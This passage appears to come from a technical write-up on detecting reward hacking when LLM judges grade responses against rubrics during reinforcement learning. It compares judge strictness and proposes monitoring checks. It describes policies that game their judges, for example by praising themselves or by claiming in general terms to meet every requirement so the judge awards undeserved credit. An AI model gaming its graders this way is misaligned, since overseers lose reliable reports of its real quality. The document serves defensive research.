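The two F1 scores are close, but GPT-5.4 mini accepts about six times as many unsupported claims as gpt-oss-120b, so a policy trained with it would learn from many more undeserved rewards. gpt-oss-120b rejects almost half of the good citations, which could slow learning or, as Leung and colleagues warn, teach a policy to cite less. The stricter judge seems safer here because a policy can't exploit a reward it doesn't get, but a developer would have to check whether the policy stops citing.

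Leung and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their study couldn't set a minimum accuracy for a reward. The planted errors came from a fixed list of 19 types. The judges caught at least about 86% of each type, but a policy in training would move towards whatever the judges miss. The results can rule out a judge that already accepts too many bad citations, but a judge that does well could still fail during training.

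### Checks to run during training

The reward rises both when the policy improves and when it finds an exploit, so a rising reward alone doesn't show which has happened. Three other checks can help.

People should regularly check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the policy's current responses by labeling the same criteria themselves, without seeing the verdicts or knowing which checkpoint wrote the responses. Most of the sample should be "met" verdicts, especially on criteria that the judge had recently been marking as unmet, because this is where false credit builds up. If the share of wrong "met" verdicts grows while the reward rises, that is the sign of failure. With 200 independent labels, an estimate of a true 10% share has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a rise to 20% would usually be visible. At RuVerBench's $10 per label, each check would cost $2,000, though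 short responses should cost less.

**A second judge left out of the reward** grades the same responses against the same rubric. Training is failing if the reward keeps rising while the second judge's score levels off or falls. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak verifier, the reward was highest at or near the end, long after the outside judges' score had peaked. A developer who saw this could stop training and go back to the checkpoint from that peak.

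The second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Arena-Hard's judge wasn't used in Liu and Wang's rewards, yet it gave its highest score to the policy that had learned to praise itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures reward hacking by a similar gap, also warns that the independent judge's errors can change as the policy changes. To reduce reward hacking, it leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on one template. This is less likely to help when a response makes a general claim to meet the requirements, because that claim can mislead the judge on whichever criteria remain.

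Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that doesn't require a judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. When the policy was trained with the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' score. Because the signal measures progress towards the rubric, it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

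**Program-checked tasks.** Prompts with word limits, forbidden words or required formats should stay out of the training set, and a program should check the responses. A falling score is a sign of failure, and so is a strict score that drops well below the loose one. The gap between the two scores was 2.4 points for Liu and Wang's starting model and 12 points for the policy trained with Rubric-ARM. A response can't pass by claiming to comply, but these tasks test only what a program can measure, so a policy that became less accurate about medicine could still pass them all.
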